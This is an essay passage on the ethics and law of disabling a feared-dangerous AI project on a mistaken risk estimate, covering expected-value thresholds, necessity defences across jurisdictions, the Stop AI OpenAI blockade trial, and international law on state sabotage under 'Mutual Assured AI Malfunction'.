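With the example's threshold of 2%, four colleagues who haven't acted are enough to make disabling the project wrong, if all four would have acted had they been alarmed. If only half would have, even nine aren't quite enough. Most people are probably very reluctant to disable somebody else's project, so the middle column overstates how much you can learn from their inaction. You learn nothing from the inaction of people who have never looked at the evidence, and people who all rely on the same leaked file shouldn't count as independent.

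Raising everyone's standards also makes them more likely to ignore a true alarm. Asking a second person adds much less of that risk. If the ten agreed to do nothing unless at least two of them were independently alarmed, the chance of stopping a harmless project would fall from 40% to about 9%. For a dangerous project, the chance of raising the alarm would fall only from 99.9% to 98.9%. This assumes that they can all talk to each other, which secrecy may prevent. But someone who could ask a well-informed colleague and prefers not to, in case the colleague disagrees, isn't being reasonable.

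### What to check, and for how long

Bolinger requires a reasonable effort to find better evidence, and suggests measuring the effort by how much the information is worth. In the example, disabling the project immediately has an expected gain of 900 units. If a week of enquiries would reveal for certain whether the run is dangerous, the actor would disable the project only in the 20% of cases where it is. The gain would be 4,900 units in each of those cases, or an average of 980 across all cases. The enquiries are therefore worth 80 units, provided that the delay doesn't matter.

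If there is a chance that the week's delay will make it too late to act, waiting is better only while that chance is below about 8%. For an actor whose estimate is 3%, on the other hand, acting immediately gains just 50 units on average, and waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 66%. The closer an estimate is to the threshold, the less excuse there is for hurrying. (No real enquiry is this conclusive, so these limits are too generous to waiting.)

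The actor in the example disables a planned run, so there is normally time to ask someone, ideally an engineer on the project or an outside evaluator who has seen the tests. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees. If they keep that promise, an actor will find it harder to claim that nobody independent could have known.

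A reasonable actor should also look for the best argument that the project is safe, and ideally discuss the case for disabling it with someone who doubts the danger. They should check whether their sources are independent, since five alarming articles may all rely on one anonymous employee. They should also find out what would happen after the project was disabled, because even an accurate risk estimate is no use if the developer can restart the run from a backup the next morning.

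Finally, an actor should ask whether someone with the authority to stop the project would do it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Officials can therefore act quickly when they want to, and an actor who never told them about the danger can't easily claim that disabling the project was necessary.

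### Why people with high estimates hold back

Many people in the AI safety movement think that the risk is well above 2%, but hardly any try to disable anything. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) observes a gap between the urgency of their claims and their openness to drastic measures. A sceptic might conclude that they don't really believe their own estimates.

The advocates' own explanation is that stopping one project wouldn't help much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites risk estimates of 10–25% and argues that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate globally. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, similarly says that competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The employees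 therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone down.

This can be true even if the estimate is very high. Someone might put the risk at 50% but think that rivals would soon make up for any project that stopped, and that disabling one would therefore remove only 1% of that risk. Given the stakes in the example, that person would do 100 units of harm to prevent an expected 50. The argument is weaker if one developer is far ahead of the others or unusually reckless, because disabling its project might then remove much more of the risk.

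Advocates of a treaty also have public support to lose. In the five national polls Hendrix describes, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, so political efforts may well fail. But wrecking a project that turned out to be harmless would probably lose the movement some of that support, and it would give every developer a reason to be more secretive, which would make the next alarm harder to check.

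Some protesters have taken drastic action that mainly harms themselves. In November 2026, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that Callender's demands include that the company stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. If Callender is wrong about the danger, nobody at the company has lost a project because of the mistake.

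Not everyone in the movement admires this restraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, criticizes another protest outside the company that month as much too friendly. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then hurried back to the microphone to explain that they meant only AI that improves itself. Tadepalli thinks the public will struggle to believe the matter is urgent when protesters are so half-hearted. Tadepalli may be right, but the remedy is a blunter speech, which does no harm if the speaker is wrong about the danger.

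## How criminal courts treat the mistaken actor

A case somewhat like the example went to trial in San Francisco in 2026. Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, over a protest in which demonstrators chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. She believed that companies like OpenAI might soon wipe out humanity, and she planned to raise the necessity defence, the claim that the defendant broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

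Some legal systems allow a defence based on any sincere belief in a danger, while others require the belief to be reasonable. In nearly all of them, courts also consider whether the danger was imminent and whether something lawful would have averted it. People who break the law to stop a large, slow danger usually lose on those questions, even if they are right about the danger.

### The Model Penal Code

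Under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, an act is justifiable if the actor believes it is necessary to avoid a harm, provided that harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent. The court takes the facts as the actor believed them but decides for itself which harm is greater, so sincerely believing that a rival's product launch would be a catastrophe does not help a defendant.

The word "reasonable" doesn't appear in this test, but an actor who was reckless or negligent in judging that the act was necessary loses the defence for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence, and only for those. A reckless actor knows there is a serious risk of being wrong and ignores it, while a negligent actor fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Section 3.09 applies the same rule to self-defence and other force against people. A defender who kills because of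 a sincere but negligent mistake may be guilty of negligent homicide but not murder.

This rule is lenient about damage to property. Under the code, purposely causing a loss of more than $5,000 is a felony, but recklessly causing it is at most a petty misdemeanour. Negligent damage is an offence only if the person used fire, explosives or something similarly dangerous. So on the natural reading, the actor in the baseless false alarm commits a petty misdemeanour if they knew how weak their evidence was, and may commit no property offence if they didn't realise it was weak.

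The code is a template, and many legislatures made it less forgiving when they borrowed from it. New York copied much of its self-defence section but added "reasonably" before "believes". The addition mattered in *People v. Goetz* (1986), which Open Casebook's *IV. Justification and Excuse* reprints. Bernhard Goetz shot and wounded four youths on a subway train after one or two of them approached him and asked for $5. Lower courts dismissed the main charges because the prosecutor had told the grand jury to apply an objective standard. New York's highest court reinstated them, holding that a sincere belief in the danger wasn't enough.

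### California's six requirements

California has no statute on necessity, so judges developed the defence themselves. The standard jury instruction, in Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires defendants to prove that:

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
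3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided;
4. they actually believed that the act was necessary;
5. a reasonable person would have believed this too;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

They must show that each item is more likely than not to be true, but no item requires the catastrophe itself to have been likely. The standard therefore does not rule out an actor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A 20% chance that a roof is about to fall in is an emergency, even though the roof will probably hold.

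The third item is more awkward. Disabling a harmless project avoids no danger, so on a literal reading the actor fails this item simply for having been wrong. That can't be the intended reading, because the fifth item would then protect nobody who was reasonably mistaken. California's courts also describe the comparison as being with the harm the defendant *sought* to avoid.

Unlike the Model Penal Code, California has no intermediate result for careless people. If the belief was unreasonable, the defence fails completely.

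Most defendants never get to argue necessity before a jury, because the judge first decides whether there is enough evidence for every element of the defence. This is also the practice in federal courts in the western United States. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, the judge reads the defendant's evidence as favourably as possible and withholds the defence if any element is still missing.

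A defendant can also lose because lawmakers have already weighed the two harms. California courts have refused the necessity defence to people who disrupted an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right, and to someone who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law allows shelters to do this. A prosecutor might argue that by regulating AI companies, a legislature has decided that they may train models. That argument is weaker if the legislature never considered the particular danger that alarmed the defendant.

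### English law

In English law, the standard for a mistake depends on which defence the actor uses.

Self-defence is the defence that allows most for mistakes. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), Williams saw a man dragging a youth along the street and punched the man, not knowing that the youth had just robbed a woman. The Court of Appeal held that Williams could rely on what he honestly believed was happening, even if the belief was unreasonable. Parliament confirmed this rule in 2008. The jury still decides whether the amount of force was reasonable, based on the facts as the defendant saw them.

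This defence may not be available to the actor in the baseless false alarm, although it looks promising, because it applies only to responses to *unlawful* acts, and training an AI model is normally lawful. In *DPP v Bayer* (2003), protesters attached themselves to tractors to stop the sowing of genetically modified maize, which they feared would contaminate neighbouring land. The High Court held that they did not have the defence, because the sowing was lawful and they didn't believe it was unlawful. By that reasoning, even the actor in the true alarm could be denied the defence.

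"Duress of circumstances" covers people who break the law because they fear death or serious injury, even if there is no unlawful attack. The fear must be reasonable as well as genuine. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Hasan* (2005) and also required a threat that the defendant reasonably expects to be carried out almost immediately. In 2001, the Court of Appeal considered the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had leaked secret documents. It said that a defendant must be acting to protect people for whom he could reasonably regard himself as responsible, and Shayler couldn't identify any. It is unclear whether a defendant could meet this requirement by claiming to be responsible for everyone.

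Section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 also gives a lawful excuse to someone who damages property to protect other property, if they believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that their means are reasonable. Under the Act, the belief must be honest but need not be justified. The section also excuses people who believe that an owner who knew about the damage and its circumstances would have consented. In *Jaggard v Dickinson* (1980), the court allowed this defence to a drunk woman who broke into a stranger's house, thinking that it belonged to a friend who wouldn't mind.

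Section 5 comes close to a purely belief-relative standard, but its protective part oddly covers only property. An actor who wrecks a project to save people's houses may have a defence under it, while one who does so to save their lives needs a different defence. Irish law closed this gap in 1997 by extending its equivalent defence to the protection of people.

The courts have also limited section 5. In *R v Hill and Hall* (1989), two women planned to cut the fence of a base in Wales used by the American military. They believed the base would attract a Soviet nuclear strike and that cutting enough fences might persuade the Americans to leave. Nobody disputed their sincerity. The Court of Appeal held that a judge must also ask objectively whether the act could count as protecting property, and that cutting a fence was too remote from preventing a nuclear war. There was also no evidence that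 the women thought an attack was imminent.

### German law

German law distinguishes more sharply between a real danger and a mistaken belief in one. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act is lawful if it is the only way to avert a present danger, the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and the act is an appropriate means.

On the prevailing view, whether there was a "danger" depends on what a well-informed observer would have predicted at the time, so the harm need not have been certain. Lawyers dispute how much this observer should know. In the reasonable false alarm, an observer who knew only what an outsider could have known would see a 20% risk, while one who knew about the developer's reassuring test results would see no danger.

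Under German law, the act was unlawful if there was no danger. But if the actor sincerely believed in facts that would have made it lawful, courts treat them as lacking the guilt required for an intentional offence. They convict only if the mistake was careless and the law punishes the negligent form of the same offence, which it generally doesn't for property damage. As under the American code, somebody who wrecks a harmless project because of a sincere but careless mistake about the facts may therefore commit no crime by doing so.

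Courts treat a mistake about the *law* differently. Suppose the actor knows that a regulator would have stepped in but thinks that a 20% risk entitles anyone to act directly. The actor understands the facts but is wrong about what the law allows, and is acquitted only if that mistake was unavoidable.

A "present" danger can last for a long time and might strike at any moment, which makes section 34 more flexible than a rule about emergencies. But climate protesters have had little success with it. In 2022, a local court in Flensburg acquitted a man who had occupied a tree to stop its felling, ruling that climate change justified the trespass. A higher court overturned the acquittal the next year, and German courts have mostly told such defendants to use the democratic process.

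### The example under each test

The two middle columns of this table cover only the mistake. They apply when the charge is damaging property by ordinary means, the actor was sincere, and every other requirement is met.

| Test | Reasonable false alarm | Baseless false alarm | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | Not guilty | Petty misdemeanour if reckless, probably nothing if negligent | The act must be necessary, and the court must agree about which harm is greater |
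| California, CALCRIM 3403 | Not guilty | Guilty | Emergency, no adequate legal alternative |
| English self-defence | Not guilty | Not guilty | The developer is probably doing nothing unlawful |
| English duress of circumstances | Not guilty | Guilty | Almost immediate threat of death or serious injury |
| English Criminal Damage Act, section 5 | Not guilty | Not guilty | Covers property only, in immediate need of protection |
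| German law | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Present danger, no milder means, substantially greater interest |

None of the six tests requires the actor to prove that a catastrophe was coming, and the actor in the baseless false alarm is clearly guilty of the full offence under only two of them. Criminal law therefore tolerates bad evidence more than most of the philosophers do. The last column shows where a real defendant would probably lose.

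### The blockade of OpenAI

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, its members often cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could "wipe us out". This is also the actor's figure. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

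On Saturday 22 February 2025, Guido Reichstadter, another member, locked OpenAI's front doors in San Francisco with a steel chain through the handles. He had just told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the doors. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), OpenAI called the police, who offered to let the protesters continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

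The defendants never denied blocking the doors. They wanted a trial because they hoped a jury would hear evidence about the danger. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out, and a judge left that decision to the trial judge. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December, though Kaufmyn, one of the defendants, hoped to issue it again. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, but on the day Kaufmyn appeared for trial she was still saying "*if* we get the necessity defense".

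The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

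It is unknown whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity, since neither the prosecutor's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions it. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, but this may just be a loose description of a guilty verdict. Kaufmyn said that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had testified as an expert. His testimony might have supported a necessity defence or only helped to explain her intentions. The case therefore does not establish that a jury considered the danger from AI and found it too small.

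If the jury did consider necessity, Kaufmyn's sincerity was probably the easiest part to prove. The timing was much harder, because even if humanity had only one to three years left, that is a long time by a court's standard for an emergency. The offices were also closed that Saturday, so it is hard to see what harm the chain prevented.

The threshold depends heavily on how much of the risk the blockade removed. Suppose the blockade did one unit of harm and removed a ten-thousandth of the risk of losing 10,000 units. The threshold would then be 1 / (0.0001 × 10,000), or 100%, so the blockade would have made sense only if catastrophe was otherwise certain. Stop AI can answer that the blockade reduced the risk through publicity. Reichstadter said that blocking the doors had "gotten attention around the world". But courts are wary of treating publicity as a way of preventing harm, as another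 Californian case shows.

### The poultry farm appeal

Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group whose members enter farms without permission to film the animals and sometimes take away sick ones. In 2018 he led several hundred people onto an egg farm in Sonoma County, and in 2019 he advised activists who went into a duck farm. Before the 2018 protest, he had investigated for nearly two years, complained repeatedly to the authorities, shown his footage to a vet, and obtained a law professor's written opinion that a necessity defence should succeed. The trial judge nevertheless refused to let the jury consider that defence.

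On 30 April 2026, a Californian appeal court agreed with her. animallaw.info's *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026) reproduces the judgment. The court didn't ask whether the animals were suffering. It was willing to assume that preventing cruelty could sometimes support the defence, but found no emergency because Hsiung and his colleagues had taken legal advice, hired a vet and trained volunteers long before they acted. It also doubted that they lacked a legal alternative, since they had reported the farms to the authorities but had not made a sworn complaint to a magistrate, which can lead to a search warrant.

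Someone who spends a month studying test results, questioning engineers and consulting a lawyer has a much better claim to a reasonable belief, but that preparation is also evidence that they weren't responding to an emergency. A person can learn slowly about a danger that will strike suddenly, so the two requirements don't strictly conflict. Still, the actor would need to show that something changed at the last moment, for example that the developer brought the run forward to the following morning.

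*Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), a transcript of the trial judge's reasoning, raises two further problems for a defendant who claims an AI emergency. Hsiung's side had also argued that salmonella from the egg farm endangered people. The judge replied that carrying off chickens didn't fit that belief, and that people who feared contaminated eggs might have stopped the delivery trucks instead. The actor in the example does at least act in a way that fits the belief. The judge also refused to let the jury hear about salmonella as a national problem, because the trial wasn't about policy. By the same reasoning, a survey in which AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% might not be admissible, while a test result from the project in question might be.

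The defence then argued mistake of fact. The judge thought this required conceding an error, so she asked which facts they now admitted having been wrong about. Many defendants in AI cases couldn't answer that honestly, because after a successful shutdown they may still not know whether the run was dangerous. A rule that protects reasonable belief directly, like the fifth item in California's instruction, doesn't force them to say whether they were right.

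Hsiung did win on a different kind of mistake. Conspiracy and trespassing with intent to interfere with a business both require "specific intent", a purpose beyond doing the act itself. The appeal court held that an honest but mistaken belief that the law of necessity allowed the trespass could show that Hsiung lacked the criminal intent for these offences. It reversed those two convictions because the trial judge hadn't let the jury consider this. But it upheld his conviction for refusing to leave the egg farm, an offence that doesn't require specific intent and carries up to six months in jail.

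The state attorney general's office complained, in a request quoted in Roemer's *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (2026), that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that the ruling turns a defendant's own moral code into one. This overstates the ruling, which concerned a belief that the act was lawful, and Hsiung had legal opinions to support his. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, adds that an opinion written to order by an activist's lawyer would probably undermine a claim of good faith. But the attorney general is right that the belief need not be correct, and the court didn't require it to be reasonable in the way that the necessity defence does. The Supreme Court of California declined to review the decision or remove its status as a precedent (*Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026*, 2026).

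Kaufmyn faced the same charge of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, so the ruling could have helped her on that count. She would have needed evidence that she thought the blockade was legal, not just that she thought it was right and was willing to go to jail for it.

### Climate and arms-factory trials in England

English judges have increasingly stopped juries from hearing arguments about the danger. In September 2026, Oxford Crown Court gave suspended sentences to two Just Stop Oil supporters who had sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic university library. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge had ruled beforehand that they could not argue that the owner would have consented, or that convicting them would be a disproportionate response to a protest.

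The consent argument once looked useful to climate protesters because a defendant could say that the owners would have agreed to the damage if they had understood how bad climate change was. Judge Silas Reid rejected it at the 2024 trial of five women who had cracked windows at JPMorgan. Real Media's *JPMorgan Sentencing* reports that he told the jury that the "circumstances of the damage" did not include any climate crisis. The Court of Appeal confirmed in March 2024 that those circumstances don't include the defendant's political or philosophical beliefs, so courts don't have to decide whether those beliefs are true.

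In February 2026, a jury at Woolwich Crown Court acquitted six Palestine Action activists of aggravated burglary over a break-in at a site near Bristol owned by the arms company Elbit Systems. It could not reach a verdict on criminal damage. Aggravated burglary requires a weapon, and the defendants said they had brought sledgehammers to break equipment, not to hurt anyone. A juror could therefore have voted to acquit them of that charge without thinking the damage was justified.

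English juries sometimes acquit even when the judge has ruled that the defendants have no legal defence. In 2021, a jury cleared six Extinction Rebellion protesters who had damaged Shell's London headquarters, even though the judge had told jurors that moral justification wasn't a lawful excuse. Judges can't order a jury to convict, and jurors don't have to give reasons. But such a verdict sets no precedent, so another jury applying the same law could convict the next defendant who does the same thing.

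| Case | Did the truth of the danger decide it? | Did the defendant's belief? | Did imminence or legal alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmyn, OpenAI blockade | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hsiung, poultry farms | No | Yes, for the two convictions reversed | Yes, both counted against necessity |
| Radcliffe Camera | No | No, the judge excluded the argument about consent | Not reported |
| Elbit, aggravated burglary | No | Possibly, since intention was in dispute | No |

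### Whether the actor should have to wait

Requiring an imminent danger can seem arbitrary when the last chance to prevent a harm comes long before the harm. Paul Robinson gives the example of a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week and brings him food each morning. A literal imminence rule would make the prisoner wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. Likewise, an AI system might be easy to stop before it is trained and impossible to stop once it has copied itself elsewhere, even if it does no harm for another year.

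A better test would be whether the actor had to act *now*. The Model Penal Code's necessity section roughly does this, since it requires the act to be necessary but doesn't mention imminence. This test would help an actor who really is facing the last chance to prevent the harm, but it would do much less for one who hasn't tried anything lawful.

In the example, disabling the project immediately has an expected gain of 900 units. Suppose the actor could warn a regulator first, which reduces the gain by 5 units, and still disable the project if the regulator refuses to act. If there is a 40% chance that the regulator stops the run and removes the whole risk, the actor has a 40% chance of gaining 1,995 units and a 60% chance of gaining 895. The expected gain from warning first is 1,335 units, which is much better than acting at once.

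Waiting for the regulator might make it too late to disable the project, but warning the regulator first is still the better choice unless the chance of being too late is above about 80%. A court that insists on legal alternatives therefore has more than a procedural reason for doing so. On these numbers, an actor who ignored the regulator made a bad decision even by their own estimate of the risk.

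The hardest case arises when the regulator has listened carefully and decided that the run may go ahead. The actor will think the lawful route has failed, but a court may think it worked, because an official with authority considered the danger and disagreed. California does allow for hopeless remedies in one setting, since a prisoner who escapes to avoid an attack can point to a history of futile complaints. But the prisoner is fleeing a specific, imminent attack, while an AI actor is usually asking a jury to overrule a public decision about a risk that everyone shares. Judges have been reluctant to allow that. When protesters who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant made such an argument in 1985, a Californian court told them that people who defy the law must bear the short-term consequences and hope that historians will be kind.

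## How international law treats a state that acts on a mistaken belief

The actor might also be a government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage foreign AI projects that seem to threaten their survival. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They expect sabotage because they think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, might dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

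Mistakes are more likely under MAIM than under nuclear retaliation, because a state acts beforehand, on what it expects a project to become. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when there is usually little doubt that one has happened. A state acting under MAIM is in much the same position as the actor in the example, except that it has an intelligence service and its target may have nuclear weapons.

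### False alarms between rivals

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can tell which projects are dangerous. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing towards superintelligence, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They might also miss a real danger, because progress can come from better algorithms, which satellite images don't show.

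Even fairly good intelligence produces many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 large foreign projects are dangerous, and an intelligence service flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want alarmed states to have options short of war, such as talks, inspections and mild sabotage, to try before anything severe. They also cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave states some time to check.

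If a second, independent assessment with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm, only about 13% of the confirmed alarms would be false, but the state would miss 19% of the dangerous projects instead of 10%. Making the second assessment independent is difficult because a rival that fools the spies may also fool the inspectors.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that at least one line is clear enough, a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors without human help, and that deterrence can work even with vague lines. Perhaps it can, but the owners of harmless projects can't keep away from a line if they don't know where it is.

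The risk of war also raises the threshold. Suppose the target in the example is a foreign power and there is a 10% chance that it responds with a war as bad as the catastrophe. That adds an expected 1,000 units to the harm of disabling the project and raises the threshold from 2% to 22%, so the actor's 20% is no longer enough. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states will learn to protect their projects against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, so that rivals could threaten those projects only with missiles.

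In October 2026, the same two philosophers and a colleague returned to the subject in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but think war would be more likely if one side's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could look at the same programmes and disagree about who is ahead.

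AI can be the source of a false alarm as well as its subject. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was entirely false, and an analyst had generated it with a large language model. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military began planning a response. The plan was to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

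Some analysts at RAND, an American research institute, would rather make states less prone to alarm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

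### Necessity

Sabotaging a project in another country will normally breach an obligation to that country. The main statement of the available defences is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of the law. They call the defences "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", and three matter here: necessity, countermeasures and self-defence.

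Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if:

- its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation it broke doesn't rule out the defence;
- it did not contribute to the situation itself.

The leading case is about a dam project on the Danube. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of locks and power plants around Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In February 1989, Hungary signed a protocol to speed up the work. But it feared damage to wetlands and to Budapest's drinking water, so it suspended work at Nagymaros that May and later abandoned its part of the project.

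The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997. It accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, and that the word "peril" implies a risk rather than past damage. But Hungary had to establish that the peril existed in 1989, and fearing a possible one wasn't enough. Both sides had submitted extensive scientific evidence, and the judges decided the case without saying whose science was better. They found that the dangers were too uncertain or too far off, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, such as treating the water or putting gravel back into the riverbed.

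The International Law Commission drew on this judgment in its commentary on Article 25. A state must establish the peril objectively and can't be the only judge of whether it exists. But the commission recognised that experts often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures, and that some uncertainty about the future doesn't defeat the plea, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril.

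These two requirements are compatible. "Objectively" means that judges decide whether the evidence was good enough, however sincere the government was. "At the time" means that they don't fault the government for what was discovered later. So despite the word "objectively", the test for the peril is close to the evidence-relative standard. A state that acts on a false alarm could pass the test if its belief was reasonable, but not if it was baseless.

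The commission doesn't say how likely a harm must be to count as a peril, so it is unclear whether a 20% risk qualifies. If peril means risk, a state should only have to establish that the risk existed, not that the catastrophe would have happened, and strong test results might do that. But the court also said that a distant peril counts as imminent only if it is certain and inevitable, and a 20% chance doesn't meet that test. A government would do better to argue that the peril was near because the dangerous run was starting the next day.

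The other conditions are probably harder to meet. Negotiation counts as an alternative even if it is slower and more expensive. The target may well regard its AI programme as an essential interest. A government that has been racing to build the same technology has arguably contributed to the danger, which would defeat a plea of necessity by either of the two countries most likely to make one.

States have sometimes accepted drastic action of this kind. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and nobody protested. But people can't see the danger from an AI project the way anyone on the coast could see the oil.

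### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach, to make that state comply again. If two states had a treaty allowing inspections of large training runs, and one refused to let the inspectors in, the other might be allowed to withhold something it owed the first. Countermeasures can't involve military force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible as far as possible. Temporarily interrupting an AI project could perhaps qualify, but permanently destroying it would be much harder to defend.

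The law is much stricter about mistakes here. Under Article 49, the other state must actually have committed a breach. According to the commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment does so at its own risk and is responsible if the assessment is wrong. So if the inspectors had simply gone to the wrong gate, good evidence of a refusal would not excuse the state that acted on it.

The commentary adds that countermeasures are no different in this respect from the other defences. This is better read as meaning that states always bear the risk of being wrong about whatever the defence requires. Countermeasures require an actual breach. Necessity requires a peril established on the evidence available at the time, so a state can be right about that and still find out later that the run was harmless. A stricter reading would make acting on a reasonable false alarm unlawful under necessity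 as well.

The case about the Danube shows that a state can misjudge its response even when the breach is real. When Hungary stopped work, Czechoslovakia built its own alternative and diverted most of the river. The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty, but held that taking so much of a shared river was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

The larger obstacle for MAIM is that no general treaty forbids a state from training a dangerous model. A state can take countermeasures only if its rival has broken an obligation. It could argue that the rival had breached the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but its case would depend on the judges agreeing.

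### Self-defence

Only self-defence could justify a military strike without the Security Council's permission. Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, the right arises "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think it also covers an attack that is about to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make sabotage defensive. Governments may plausibly make this argument, but it stretches the law considerably, because a training run is not an attack and the rival may not have decided what to do with the result.

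In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, without first settling whether Israel was right about the weapons, and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

The *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 deals with a mistake about who had attacked. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. In April 1988, a mine damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran both times and attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf.

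The International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible, and found that it hadn't. The judges called the evidence about the mine, which included similar mines found aboard an Iranian vessel, highly suggestive but not conclusive. They also held that the test of whether force was necessary is strict and objective, and leaves the attacking state no discretion.

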